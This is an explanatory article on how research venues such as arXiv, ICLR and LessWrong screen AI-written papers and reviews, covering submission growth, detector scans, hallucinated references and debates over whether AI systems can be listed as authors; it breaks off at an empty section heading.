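# AI-written contributions to research: provenance, vouching and moderation

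## How research venues screen contributions, and what counts as AI-written

Research venues are places that publish research writing, mainly journals, conferences, preprint servers (sites that post papers before peer review) and online forums. Every venue has a screen, a procedure for deciding what gets in, and most of these procedures date from a time when a plausible paper took weeks or months to write. Language models, AI systems such as Claude, GPT and Gemini that produce text, can now write one in hours. Gault (2026) reported for the news site 404 Media that arXiv, a large preprint server, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. How venues should respond depends partly on what their screens could catch before language models.

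### Journals and conferences

At a journal, an editor reads a submission first and may reject it without review, which is called desk rejection. The editor sends the rest to reviewers, usually two to four unpaid researchers in the same field, who check for errors and judge novelty and importance. The editor then decides based on their advice. Computer science conferences follow much the same process on a fixed calendar, and in that field they carry more prestige than journals. They also host workshops, which are smaller meetings on a single theme with a lower standard for acceptance. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that in 2025 the main conference at ICLR, a leading machine learning venue, accepted 32% of submissions and one of its workshops accepted 70%.

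Acceptance means that a few specialists read the paper and thought it sound and worth having. It doesn't mean that other specialists would have agreed, and peer review was inconsistent even before it had to deal with machine-written papers. In 2021 NeurIPS, another leading machine learning conference, had separate groups judge the same submissions. In the comparison that Lu and colleagues draw from this experiment, human decisions have a balanced accuracy of 66%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If one group's verdicts are treated as correct, the other group rejected 52% of the papers it should have accepted and accepted 17% of those it should have rejected.

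### Preprint servers

The physicist Paul Ginsparg founded arXiv in 1991, and it now holds more than three million papers, mostly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Volunteers with expertise in each subject look at new submissions before they appear. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of the job, a moderator typically looks at about ten papers a day, which takes about ten minutes. Papers go up without any action from the moderator unless they are in the wrong category or don't look like scholarship.

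A minute per paper is too little time to find a mistake in a proof, and moderation was never meant to find one. In *Moderating principles* (2022), a moderator who had looked after arXiv's computational linguistics section and its predecessor for more than two decades wrote that the role of a preprint repository is "open distribution, not vetting". A paper appears on arXiv because somebody judged it to be of scholarly interest, and readers must work out for themselves whether it is correct. SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, takes a similar approach. Its *Moderation Policy* requires scholarly content that is at least minimally informative, involves no peer review, and sets a target of three days for posting.

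Data & Society, a research institute, reports that arXiv's filter is nicknamed "career review". In a close-knit field, an experienced moderator can tell at a glance whether an author knows the literature and the methods. A paper announcing that Einstein was wrong fails this test because its author shows no grasp of why the claim is improbable or who has dealt with it before, not because the claim is new. But the moderator is judging surface signs of training, and a language model trained on the literature can reproduce those signs whether or not the paper contains a real result.

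### Forums

LessWrong, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, is a forum for people who want to reason better, and AI has become one of its main subjects. Its moderators read every user's first post and first comment before it goes live. They have little time for each, and in *LW team is adjusting moderation policy* they compare a newcomer's first post to an admissions essay and ask for the main point in about three sentences. According to the *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, readers then vote posts up or down, and the votes of users with a good record can count for more. A user whose vote total ("karma") turns negative, or who has several downvoted submissions in a row, goes back under review. The moderators also publish rejected submissions, without the username, on a page where anyone can check their decisions.

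The Alignment Forum is a smaller site that the LessWrong team has run since 2018 on the same database. It screens contributions mostly by membership. In 2021 it had between 50 and 100 members who could post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Forum, according to its FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. To join, a candidate needed several existing members to be excited about their work, and working in the field professionally wasn't enough. Everyone else could submit a post and wait a few days for a decision.

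The EA Forum is a site for the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. AI risk is one of its large topics. The forum's moderators can take a post off the front page, where most readers would find it, without removing it from the site. Tremlett and Francis (2026) write in *EA Forum LLM-use policy* that they have been doing this more often with weak or off-topic writing.

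A new post by an established user on any of these sites comes with almost no assurance of quality. Readers judge it afterwards through votes and comments, and a high score means that they wanted more posts like it. LessWrong also lets readers vote separately on whether they agree with a comment.

### Why alignment research appears there

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. It includes the mathematics of agents, experiments on language models, and arguments about how governments and companies will behave, and a fair amount of it would be unfamiliar to reviewers at a computer science conference. The founders of the Alignment Forum considered journals and conferences but chose a website. In their FAQ, they call the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers don't yet agree on its basic methods, and argue that immediate publication and rating by many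 readers would help it form standards faster.

*An alignment journal features and policies*, a plan for a peer-reviewed journal in the field, criticizes nearly every existing outlet. It says that conferences are still slow and their reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated, and that workshops filter poorly and give an author no formal publication to show an employer. The project's first announcement, *An alignment journal coming soon*, proposes to pay reviewers. People launching a journal have a reason to think poorly of the alternatives, and when the idea came up earlier, in *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, one commenter replied that outlets with robust peer review already existed. Another remark in that discussion was that the Forum has a house style, so anyone who reads only the Forum misses alignment work from academic groups such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

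Much of the field's writing appears on the forums. A good deal of the rest goes to arXiv, often before submission to a conference. Referees may never review work that stays on a forum or on arXiv, in which case most of the checking it gets is a moderator's quick look and readers' reactions.

### From assisted text to autonomous agents

"AI-written" can mean anything from text with corrected punctuation to a paper that no person has read. Here, text is AI-assisted when its wording is mainly a person's and a model helped with research, feedback or light editing. It is AI-written when the wording comes mainly from a model, whoever submits it. *Project Rachel* (2025), an experiment in giving an AI system a scholarly identity, uses a similar pair of terms. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) treats writing as a continuous range from polishing to full generation, which is closer to practice. Four cases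 show where the distinction is difficult to apply.

Text with AI-corrected grammar is easy to classify, because it is AI-assisted by anyone's standard. The STM Association's *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation* (2025), produced by a group of academic publishers, divides AI use into nine classes and gives language correction its own class, separate from drafting text. The association's 2023 guidelines advised that authors needn't disclose language correction.

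A dictated draft that a model cleans up is harder to classify. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, a 2026 post by LessWrong's moderators, defined "LLM output" to include human text that a model had "substantially" edited. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, objected in the comments. Nanda often dictates a rough draft, gives the audio to Gemini with samples of earlier posts and an instruction to keep the same voice, and then edits the result. Read literally, the definition seemed to cover several of Nanda's best-known posts. A moderator replied that transcription was a separate use they hadn't had in mind when writing the definition, and put the line somewhere between changing a few scattered sentences and rewriting several in a row or adding paragraphs. Nanda's posts were fine by that test. But "cleaning up" can mean deleting stutters or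 rewriting every clumsy sentence, so the same practice can produce either AI-assisted or AI-written text.

An essay is AI-written if a model wrote its sentences from the writer's bullet points, even if every idea and the order are the writer's own. The publishers' classification puts text that a model generates from prompts, or significantly expands, under drafting. On LessWrong, the text still counts as AI-written if the writer goes over the model's draft by hand.

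Autonomous agents are at the far end. These are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. The AI Scientist, built by Lu and colleagues, comes close to full autonomy. They gave it the theme of an ICLR workshop, the limitations of deep learning. It generated ideas, searched an index of papers to rule out those too similar to existing work, wrote and ran the code, plotted the results and filled in a conference template section by section. The researchers picked the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit them. With the organisers' consent, they submitted three of the papers to the workshop, where they were among the 43 under review. The reviewers knew that some papers were AI-generated but not which ones. One of the three scored 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it as planned. The team judged that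 none of the three would have met the standard of the main conference.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours on one fault in a model's behaviour. Each proposes a remedy, writes a short paper on it, gets its code approved, trains the model and posts the score to a forum the agents share. *Preprint servers of AI generated papers* lists several public servers for AI-written papers, along with AgentRxiv, a framework in which groups of agents upload reports and retrieve one another's.

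These cases classify texts by who chose the words, which can be very different from who did the research. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference that asked for papers with an AI system as lead author. It received 315 submissions, and the organisers desk-rejected 62 as incomplete. For the other 253, authors estimated the human and AI shares of the work at four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiment, analysing the data, and writing. By these estimates, AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of the papers, and in 14.9% of those accepted. People kept a larger share of the early stages than of the analysis and writing. The estimates are self-reported and come from an event that invited AI-led work, so they don't show how people and AI divide research in general.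 They do show that a single figure for "AI use" can hide large differences between stages. If an agent ran a paper's experiments and a person wrote its sentences, the paper counts as AI-assisted on a scale of wording, and LessWrong's moderators treat it as human writing.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) sorts systems into six levels, from 0, where AI is an ordinary tool, to 5, where it picks its own problems and needs no human in the process of discovery. King stresses that the levels measure only human intervention, so they don't show whether the work is any good. A level 3 system, confined to a question that people have set, may find something important while a level 5 system produces nothing of value.

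### Provenance, vouching and moderation

Lu and colleagues call their workshop paper fully AI-generated. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) rates their system, The AI Scientist, only L2 on its own five-level scale. At L2, AI does substantial parts of the research, but people verify it, accept it and take responsibility for it. Both descriptions are fair, because "fully AI-generated" describes how the paper was produced, while the L2 rating reflects who takes responsibility for it.

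Discussions of AI in research often conflate provenance, vouching and moderation. Provenance is information about who or what produced a text, and how. A person vouches for a text by publicly accepting responsibility for it. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025), for example, asked users to "vouch for everything" in a text they had written with AI. Moderation is the venue's quick decision to admit, label, demote or refuse a contribution.

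A hypothetical paper shows that provenance, vouching and acceptance are separate questions. Suppose a doctoral student, Ana, asks an agent whether training a small language model to refuse dangerous requests also makes it refuse harmless ones. Over a weekend, the agent designs the tests, trains sixty models, finds a modest effect and writes eight pages. Ana reads the code, repeats three of the runs, deletes two references that turn out not to exist, and submits the paper under her own name. The agent still wrote the text and did most of the research, so Ana's checking doesn't change the paper's provenance. She vouches for the paper, and can do so because she knows how the result was produced. Whether it is accepted depends on the venue. An arXiv moderator might well pass it, a workshop might take it, and reviewers at a main conference might find the effect too small to merit publication.

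Suppose Ana never opened the file. Apart from the two false references, the text is nearly the same and her name is still at the top, so a moderator with only a minute to check it could easily let it through. But she can't really vouch for the paper, because she couldn't answer any questions about the sixty models. Or suppose she ran every experiment and wrote every sentence herself, but another group had published the same finding a year earlier. A journal may still refuse the paper, even though its provenance is human and she can fully vouch for it. If the agent instead uploads the paper by itself to a server for AI-generated work, the paper is accepted without anyone vouching for it.

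Many rules on AI in research use the answer to one of these questions to settle another. A venue that refuses all AI-written text decides admission by provenance, so it would reject both Ana's checked paper and the unread one. A venue that only requires a named author to take responsibility would admit both, at least until somebody asked the author about the results. Neither rule tests whether the finding is true. That would take a referee days, and the moderator has about a minute.

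## The growth in machine-written submissions

### arXiv's counts

The load on arXiv's moderators grew much faster in the past two years than before. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) gives the number of submissions in three Septembers: 9,869 in 2016, 20,569 in 2024 and 40,363 in 2026, a record for any month. Submissions grew by about 10% a year up to 2024 and 40% a year since. At the earlier rate, arXiv would have received about 24,700 papers in September 2026, some 15,600 fewer than it did. That month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

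The rise was steepest in AI. Avasthi (2026), in a blog post criticising arXiv's response, says arXiv's artificial intelligence category, cs.AI, grew more than sixfold over the same two years. Gault gives a sixfold rise for computer science as a whole, but that is hard to reconcile with a total that only doubled, since computer science is one of arXiv's largest subjects. Papers in cs.AI are about AI but not necessarily written by it. Some of the category's growth must come from people moving into a fashionable field, though we can't tell how much from the count alone.

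arXiv's staff do say what kind of paper bothers them. When they announced a cap on submissions per author in October 2026, they complained of thin papers with a narrow scope, of "salami" papers that slice one study into several, and of dense papers written by AI. Take Ana's sixty-model study of refusals from the previous section. A thin version would report the effect for one model and one set of prompts. A salami version would spread the sixty models over six papers. arXiv doesn't define "dense", but the word presumably means long technical text in which a reader has to dig for the claim.

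Researchers were splitting single studies into several papers long before language models existed. But each extra paper used to take weeks to write, which limited how many they produced from one study.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a relatively small share of authors submit many of the low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers can wait days or weeks. His statement, which Gault quotes, includes no figures.

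### The ICLR 2026 scan

ICLR makes its submissions and reviews public, so outsiders can examine them. According to *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025), the AI researcher Graham Neubig suspected that a model had written some reviews and offered a reward on X to anyone who could scan everything submitted for the 2026 conference. Max Spero, chief executive of Pangram Labs, answered the next day. His company sells a detector, which estimates from a text's wording alone how much of it a model wrote.

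Pangram ran its AI-detection software on 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews. Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, reports that the software classified 15,899 reviews as fully AI-written and detected some AI use in more than half. The papers contained less AI text. According to a daily.dev summary of news coverage, about 61% were mostly human-written, 9% were more than half AI text, and about 1% were fully AI-written.

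Pangram has an interest in these numbers, and Emi's post ends by urging conferences and publishers to adopt detection. The best reason to take the numbers seriously is that Pangram ran the same software on ICLR's reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, as a control, and it labelled none of them fully AI-written. If that result holds, false alarms can't account for much of the 21%. The count of papers is more likely to be too low than too high, because ICLR had already desk-rejected some fully AI-written submissions and taken them down before Pangram collected the rest. *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows*, a researcher's commentary on the scan, adds that the software seems to have missed some plainly machine-written reviews.

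The reviews were much more machine-written than the papers, probably because authors choose to write their papers and usually spend months on them, while reviewers are given a batch of other people's papers and a deadline. ICLR (2026) counted 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, a little over four each, and a reviewer with four papers to read and no time may well paste one into a chatbot. Emi found that the AI-written reviews were longer and gave higher scores, and infers that these reviewers had let the AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews. According to the commentary, earlier analyses had found AI-written reviews to be harsher than human ones, so the direction of any bias is unsettled.

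A later count found a far higher share among papers. NeurIPS ran Pangram on the 969 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments, and 273 of them (28.2%) scored 100%. That score means the software found AI-generated text in every stretch of the paper. The organisers caution that it doesn't mean a model wrote every word, but the result still surprised them. Position papers are nearly all prose, which makes them the easiest kind to hand to a model, so the jump from 1% to 28% isn't a trend.

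### Survey papers

Survey papers are also easy for a model to write, because they summarise a field, need no experiments, and draw entirely on text that the model can search and paraphrase. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (Lin, Shan and colleagues, 2025) compares the flood of surveys to a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines send a website so many requests that real visitors can't get through.

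Researchers collected 10,063 computer science papers posted on arXiv between 2020 and 2024 with a word such as "survey", "review" or "taxonomy" in the title. Both the yearly number of papers and their average score from a free AI detector rose throughout the period, and faster from about 2022. The researchers also found more authors every year who had posted more than three surveys in a month with fewer than two collaborators. That pace is hard to explain if the author read the literature. On one new topic, the Model Context Protocol (a standard for connecting models to outside tools), more than five surveys appeared in about a month.

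Their argument is mainly about readers. The tenth survey of a popular subject adds almost nothing, but a newcomer looking for a reliable overview still has to sort through all ten. People also use surveys to learn which questions are open, so a shallow one may leave a student believing nothing remains to be done. Weak surveys that cite one another can also push better work down the search results.

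The argument is stronger than some of the evidence for it. In ten recent surveys of one machine learning topic, Lin and colleagues found that any two shared about 60 to 70% of their references, which they read as a possible sign of a common machine source. But careful people surveying the same topic would also cite many of the same papers, and Lin and colleagues had no comparison group of older, human-written surveys to show how many. The growth in the number of surveys is similarly ambiguous, because the field was growing too.

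### Hallucinated references

A hallucinated reference is an AI-generated citation to a work that does not exist. It is the easiest sign of careless AI use to count, because anyone can look up the title. Several groups counted hallucinated references in 2026, but their methods differ enough to produce very different counts.

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Most references in such papers carry an identifier, a code that links to the publisher's or the PubMed database's record of the work. The team compared each of these records with the citation. If the two didn't match, the team searched several databases for the cited title and counted the reference as fabricated if they couldn't find it. ThePrint, a news site, reports a total of 4,046 fabricated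 references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained uncorrected. Some cases may not involve an AI model, as the letter also lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research, as possible causes.

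*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many references language models have invented, without identifying which ones. The team searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv for biology and SSRN for social science) and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. Some searches always fail because software misreads a title or no database lists the work. The failure rate was steady until late 2022 and then rose, and the team attributes the excess over the earlier rate to hallucination by models. By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. They project 146,932 hallucinated references across the four collections for 2025, assuming that the trend up to August held for the rest of the year.

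The two audits give very different counts for biomedicine. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 hallucinated references in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, about twice what Topaz's team found in three years. Much of the gap is probably because Topaz's team could check only references with an identifier, about 97 million out of 126 million, and a made-up reference may well have none. Zhao's excess method could overcount, because it would also include real references whose titles became harder to find after 2022 for other reasons. Both teams place the sharpest rise in mid-2024, so the trend is more reliable than the totals.

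Counts at conferences are smaller and easier to verify. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked every 2024 and 2025 paper from three large conferences on language processing and found nearly 300 with at least one hallucinated reference, half of them at the most recent meeting. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. A reanalysis of the results, *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), counts 100 hallucinated references in 53 papers, and each paper had passed three to five reviewers. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a rise from 3 to 17 between the 2025 and 2026 proceedings of the SIGCSE conference.

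That last study also shows why people need to check such counts. It began with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five checking tools on 104 hand-verified references, 33 of them faulty. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 valid references. The tool with the fewest false alarms still flagged 20 valid references and missed 15 faulty ones. A venue that rejected papers based on any of these tools alone would punish many honest authors.

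The distribution of hallucinated references is perhaps more informative than their number. Zhao and colleagues found one or two in each of many ordinary-looking papers, rather than the few junk papers full of them that they had expected. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references failed to match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which half or more failed rose by only 0.1. This doesn't contradict Dietterich, who was talking about who uses up moderators' time, but it does mean that stopping the worst offenders would leave most of the false references in place. A single invented reference proves only that nobody looked that work up, and the paper's experiment may still be sound.

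Existing screening catches few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues, who include arXiv's founder, Paul Ginsparg, had access to 30,981 papers that arXiv's moderators had rejected. Those papers had 4.5 times the hallucination rate of accepted ones, so the moderators were picking out careless work even though checking references isn't their job. Still, an estimated 78.8% of the hallucinated references got past them. When the team traced bioRxiv preprints to their published journal versions, 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

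### Cheap writing and expensive reading

Models have made writing a paper much less work, but a person still needs about as long as before to read one. Suppose each submission to arXiv takes ten minutes of somebody's time, allowing a minute or so for a moderator's first look and the rest for second opinions and correspondence. Submissions in September 2024 would then have needed about 3,430 hours of work, and those in September 2026 about 6,730. At 160 hours a month each, that is 21 full-time people in 2024 and 42 in 2026, and arXiv relies on volunteers for much of this work. At one minute per submission, the totals fall to about 340 and 670 hours, but the work still doubles.

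The time needed to write a paper used to keep some weak papers from being submitted. Boboris describes a "practical limit" on how fast people could produce papers, which left moderators with only a few extreme cases to restrain. Suppose a paper takes 200 hours to write and has a 5% chance of acceptance. Each acceptance would take an average of 4,000 hours of writing, so the author wouldn't bother. If a model cuts the writing to five hours per paper, that average falls to 100 hours. Someone who needs a line on a CV could then sensibly submit twenty weak papers, and the venue would have to read them all.

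Some people submit papers for review without reviewing any themselves. ICLR found that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author who was also reviewing for the conference, and that about 40% of those submissions came from people who had submitted several of them.

The obvious response is to have models do the reading, and the scan showed that many reviewers have already tried this without asking. The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi cites, points out that checking whether an AI-written review is any good takes about as much work as reviewing the paper. Checking references is much simpler, but a person still has to spend a few minutes at a search engine on each false alarm.

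Researchers appear to post more papers after they start using language models. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million preprints from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, dated from January 2018 to June 2024. They built a detector by comparing abstracts from before 2023 with versions rewritten by GPT-3.5, and used an author's first flagged abstract as the date of adoption. They compared each adopter's output before and after that date with the output of similar researchers who had not adopted. Adopters went on to post 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN. The gains were largest for scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, close to 90% on bioRxiv and SSRN, which fits the idea that models save the most time for people writing in a second language.

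The same team scored the complexity of each paper's prose from the length of its sentences and words, and checked whether the paper had reached a journal or conference by June 2024. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication among papers that people had written unaided, but a worse chance among papers with signs of a model. Review scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal. An editor who takes fluent technical writing as a sign of a careful author would now be misled, at least for papers written with a model's help. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on the author's reputation and university. That would hurt the second-language researchers who had gained the most.

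The output figures deserve some caution. People who were about to have a productive year may have been the most likely to try a new tool, and an author who posts more papers has more chances to be flagged by the detector. The paper states that it hasn't shown cause and effect. Its data also end before reasoning models and research agents arrived, so the figures reflect much weaker systems than those behind the 2026 submissions.

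### Good work done faster

Avasthi argues that much of the growth in submissions is real science done faster, because AI tools, lab automation or agents running analyses overnight can take a researcher from a question to a result in days instead of months. Avasthi's post is a small example of the faster method. Avasthi dictated the ideas to Claude, had it organise them, and then challenged and revised the draft.

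*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of what papers look like, offers Avasthi some support. It analysed the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Certain words that models favour, such as "underscore", became much more common after 2022. But the variety of vocabulary showed no significant break in 2022, and the density of scientific terms kept rising as before. The number of papers did grow faster after 2022 in computer science and physics, which the team attributes to language models. Health and life sciences show a similar jump in 2023, but the likely cause there is a pandemic slump the year before.

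This is less reassuring than it sounds. The study measures surface features of the text, which models imitate well whether or not the underlying experiment shows anything. The arXiv half of the sample also excludes submissions that moderators rejected, and the data end before the record months of 2026.

Most of the figures in circulation don't distinguish weak work from good work done faster. arXiv's totals count every submission once, whether it reports a breakthrough or a small piece of a study split across several papers. The sixfold growth of cs.AI, the 9,000 support tickets and the output gains that Kusumegi and colleagues measured have the same limitation. Pangram's percentages describe only the wording, so they don't separate a strong result that a model wrote up from a worthless one.

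There is some evidence about the quality of these submissions. Emi found that reviewers gave lower scores to ICLR papers with more AI text, which suggests that the heavily machine-written ones were worse on average in late 2025. ICLR accepted submissions with no author among the reviewers at about half the rate of those with one. Of the first group, the chairs say that many clearly contained low-quality or AI-generated material, but also that many were excellent. Zhao and colleagues note that arXiv's rejection rates have risen rapidly since late 2022. A growing share of weak papers could explain this, but so could moderators becoming stricter or more suspicious of a certain style.

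## Whether an AI system can be an author

Most journals accept papers that a language model helped to write, but they don't let the model be listed as an author. The rule most journals follow comes from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals in every field, and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which sets the standard in medicine. In a position statement of 13 February 2023, which it has not revised since, COPE (2023) holds that AI tools "cannot be listed as an author of a paper". ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* tells authors not to list an AI system as an author or co-author. In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added a section to its recommendations, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which repeats the ban and also tells authors not to cite an AI system as an author.

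Mathematics, where AI systems have had their most striking results, has the same rule. The American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* adopts COPE's wording. The London Mathematical Society's *Artificial Intelligence*, updated in November 2025, excludes generative AI tools from authorship because they can't be accountable for all aspects of the work. *Project Rachel* reports that the five largest academic publishers also typically require human authors. Breaking the rule can lead to retraction. COPE's 2025 retraction guidelines, as Library Learning Space (2025) summarises them, tell journals to retract work if they can't verify who the authors are or who is accountable.

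### The argument from responsibility

ICMJE has four criteria for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the design of the work or to its data and their analysis, drafted the paper or reviewed it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all of the work. People who meet only some of these criteria belong in the acknowledgements.

A model can now meet the criteria about contribution, since agents already design experiments, run them and draft the papers. The case against AI authors therefore rests on approval and accountability. COPE adds that an AI tool can't declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright, and it calls authors "liable for any breach of publication ethics". Put together, the argument runs:

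1. An author must approve the final text, answer for its accuracy, declare any interests that might bias it, and be open to sanction if it turns out to be careless or dishonest.
2. An AI system can do none of these things.
3. So an AI system cannot be an author.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Journals already make exceptions to premise 1. They publish papers by researchers who died before the final draft, and a dead author can't approve the text, answer questions about it or be penalized. People accept this because a living co-author can do all three. In practice, journals seem to need only one person on the byline to meet the conditions. On that reading, the argument rules out a paper signed only by a model, but not one that lists a model beside a person who answers for everything.

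ICMJE's written criteria are stricter than this because, in a long author list, it is easy for everyone to assume that somebody else checked the analysis. Each author should be able to say which co-author is responsible for which part, and should have confidence in the others' integrity. An AI co-author can never be held responsible, so including one makes it easier for the others to shift blame.

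Premise 2 contains four claims, and they are not equally strong. One concerns approval, which is supposed to commit someone who could have refused and who has to live with the decision. A model may well object when asked whether it approves a draft, but the person running it can reword the question, ask again and keep the answer they prefer.

Answering for accuracy can mean explaining and correcting the work, or bearing the consequences when it is wrong. Models are getting good at explaining. Anthropic published an earlier mathematical paper by Claude alongside the model's account of how it found the result and detailed transcripts. On 13 August 2026 it replaced the paper with a version that Claude had revised to make the proof clearer. This is more than many human authors do for their readers. But Claude didn't handle its own correspondence, so someone at Anthropic had to decide that the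 paper needed revising and ask Claude to do it. ICMJE expects a corresponding author to be available to respond to critiques after publication, but a reader can't write to a model that its developer has retired or never released.

The claim about interests is the weakest of the four. COPE argues that AI tools can't declare interests because they are "non-legal entities", but declaring an interest mostly requires knowing about it. If a Claude-written paper compared Anthropic's models with a competitor's, the conflict would be obvious, and either the model or a person could state it in one sentence. Signing a licence does require a legal person, but that person needn't be the author. COPE concludes from these points that an AI system can't be an author, but they show only that a paper needs a human or an organisation behind it.

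The argument is strongest when applied to sanctions. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors who submit unchecked model output to arXiv risk a year's suspension. This gives researchers who rely on arXiv to circulate their work a strong reason to check the references before submitting. A model has no career to protect, and its developer may well have replaced it before the year is up. The developer could retrain the model after an embarrassing error, which might prevent more bad papers than a suspension would, but the developer, rather than the model, would then be responding to the sanction.

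### Whether a company could answer for its model

A company is a legal person, so COPE's objection about non-legal entities doesn't apply to it. It can sign a licence, declare its interests and be sued, and it has a reputation to lose. It can also publish a correction with an authority that a model lacks. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that the company then corrected its announcement to acknowledge the contribution of Spanish researchers, who say the method is theirs.

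ICMJE would still not accept a company's name by itself. It allows a group to sign a paper, but the corresponding author has to identify the members who take credit and responsibility for it. This seems sensible, because a company can easily survive a bad paper, and if no employee is named on it, nobody's reputation among other researchers depends on it.

The bigger limitation is that a company would answer only for the papers it chose to publish. Suppose Ana, the student from the earlier example, has Claude run her sixty-model study. Anthropic has never seen her paper and has no reason to take responsibility for it. Nearly all AI-written papers submitted to arXiv must be like Ana's, sent in by someone who used a commercial model. Companies could take responsibility for a few showcase results, but the only candidate for any other paper is the person who submitted it.

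### Credit, responsibility and origin

The word "author" covers credit for the work, responsibility for it, and a record of where it came from. When people wrote their own papers, the same names usually served for all three, apart from some well-known abuses. When a model is involved, each of the three can need a different name.

The journals' rule is mainly about responsibility, and it guarantees that every paper has a human name on it. It handles credit less well. Leaving the model off the byline doesn't harm it, since it has no career, but people who use bylines to make hiring decisions may credit a person with a machine's idea. It is often unclear how much credit the person deserves. The mathematician Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, considers a theorem that a model proves after hundreds or thousands of prompts. Somebody chose the problem, guided the search and picked out the final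 argument, which is real work but not what mathematicians have usually meant by proving a theorem. Trombetti proposes a public site where mathematicians could examine such results, correct them and settle who should get credit for what.

Leaving AI systems out of the byline does the most harm to the record of a paper's origin. Under ICMJE's rules, authors disclose a model's help with writing in the acknowledgements and its use for data, analysis or figures in the methods section. The byline names only people, and MEDLINE, the main index of medical research, takes its list of authors from the byline. Someone who finds the paper in a search or a reference list therefore sees only human authors, even if the paper itself fully discloses the model's use.

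In research ethics, a guest author is credited for work they didn't do, and a ghost author does the work but is left off the byline. If a model produces a whole paper and a person submits it under their own name, the person is a guest author and the model is a ghost author. *Project Rachel* argues that leaving out a model is the same ethical violation as leaving out a human ghostwriter, because both mislead readers about where the ideas came from.

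An unmentioned model is only partly like a human ghostwriter. The ghostwriter loses credit, which the model doesn't, and may be working for someone, such as a drug company, whose involvement the authors want to hide. A sentence in the methods section disclosing the model's use would repair most of the harm to readers. A guest author usually misleads readers more, because they take the name to mean that somebody can answer their questions, and if Ana never opened the file, nobody can. Adding Claude to the byline would make the paper's origin clearer but wouldn't solve that problem. Banning Claude from the byline wouldn't solve it either, because the ban ensures only that a person has signed.

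GenRxiv, an archive for research that AI substantially generated, emphasizes responsibility even more than the journals do. Its authors must be people with an ORCID, a number that identifies a researcher across publications, and they must have checked the work for accuracy. They don't have to say what the AI did. A reader knows who is responsible for a paper and can guess from the archive's name that a model did much of the work, but can't tell whether the model wrote the introduction or had the idea.

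A more accurate record could still leave humans responsible for the work. ICMJE already encourages journals to publish a statement of what each contributor did, and that statement could include what the model did. *Project Rachel* suggests putting the information where databases would pick it up, with a metadata field for human and AI authorship, ORCIDs reserved for people, and a separate "AI Author ID" for machines. It concedes that AI systems can't be held accountable as authors are, and proposes distinguishing those who can contribute ideas from those who can bear responsibility, which would make it much less important whether the first group are called "authors".

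### Experiments with AI authors

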